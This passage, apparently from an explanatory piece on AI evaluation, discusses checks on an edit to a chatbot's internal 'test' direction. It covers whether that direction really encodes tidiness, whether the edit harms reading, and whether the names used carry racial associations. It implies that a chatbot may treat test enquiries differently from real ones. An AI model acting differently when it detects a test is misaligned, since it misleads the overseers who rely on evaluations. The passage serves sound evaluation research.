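But the edit might have changed something else. If all the test enquiries were tidy and all the real ones were full of typing errors, the direction thought to represent tests might only represent tidiness. The housing specialist could check this by adding untidy tests and tidy real enquiries. The safety researcher would want to check that the edit hadn't just made the chatbot worse at reading. Without the specialist, the safety researcher might have used names that the model doesn't connect with any race, and found no gap in either version.
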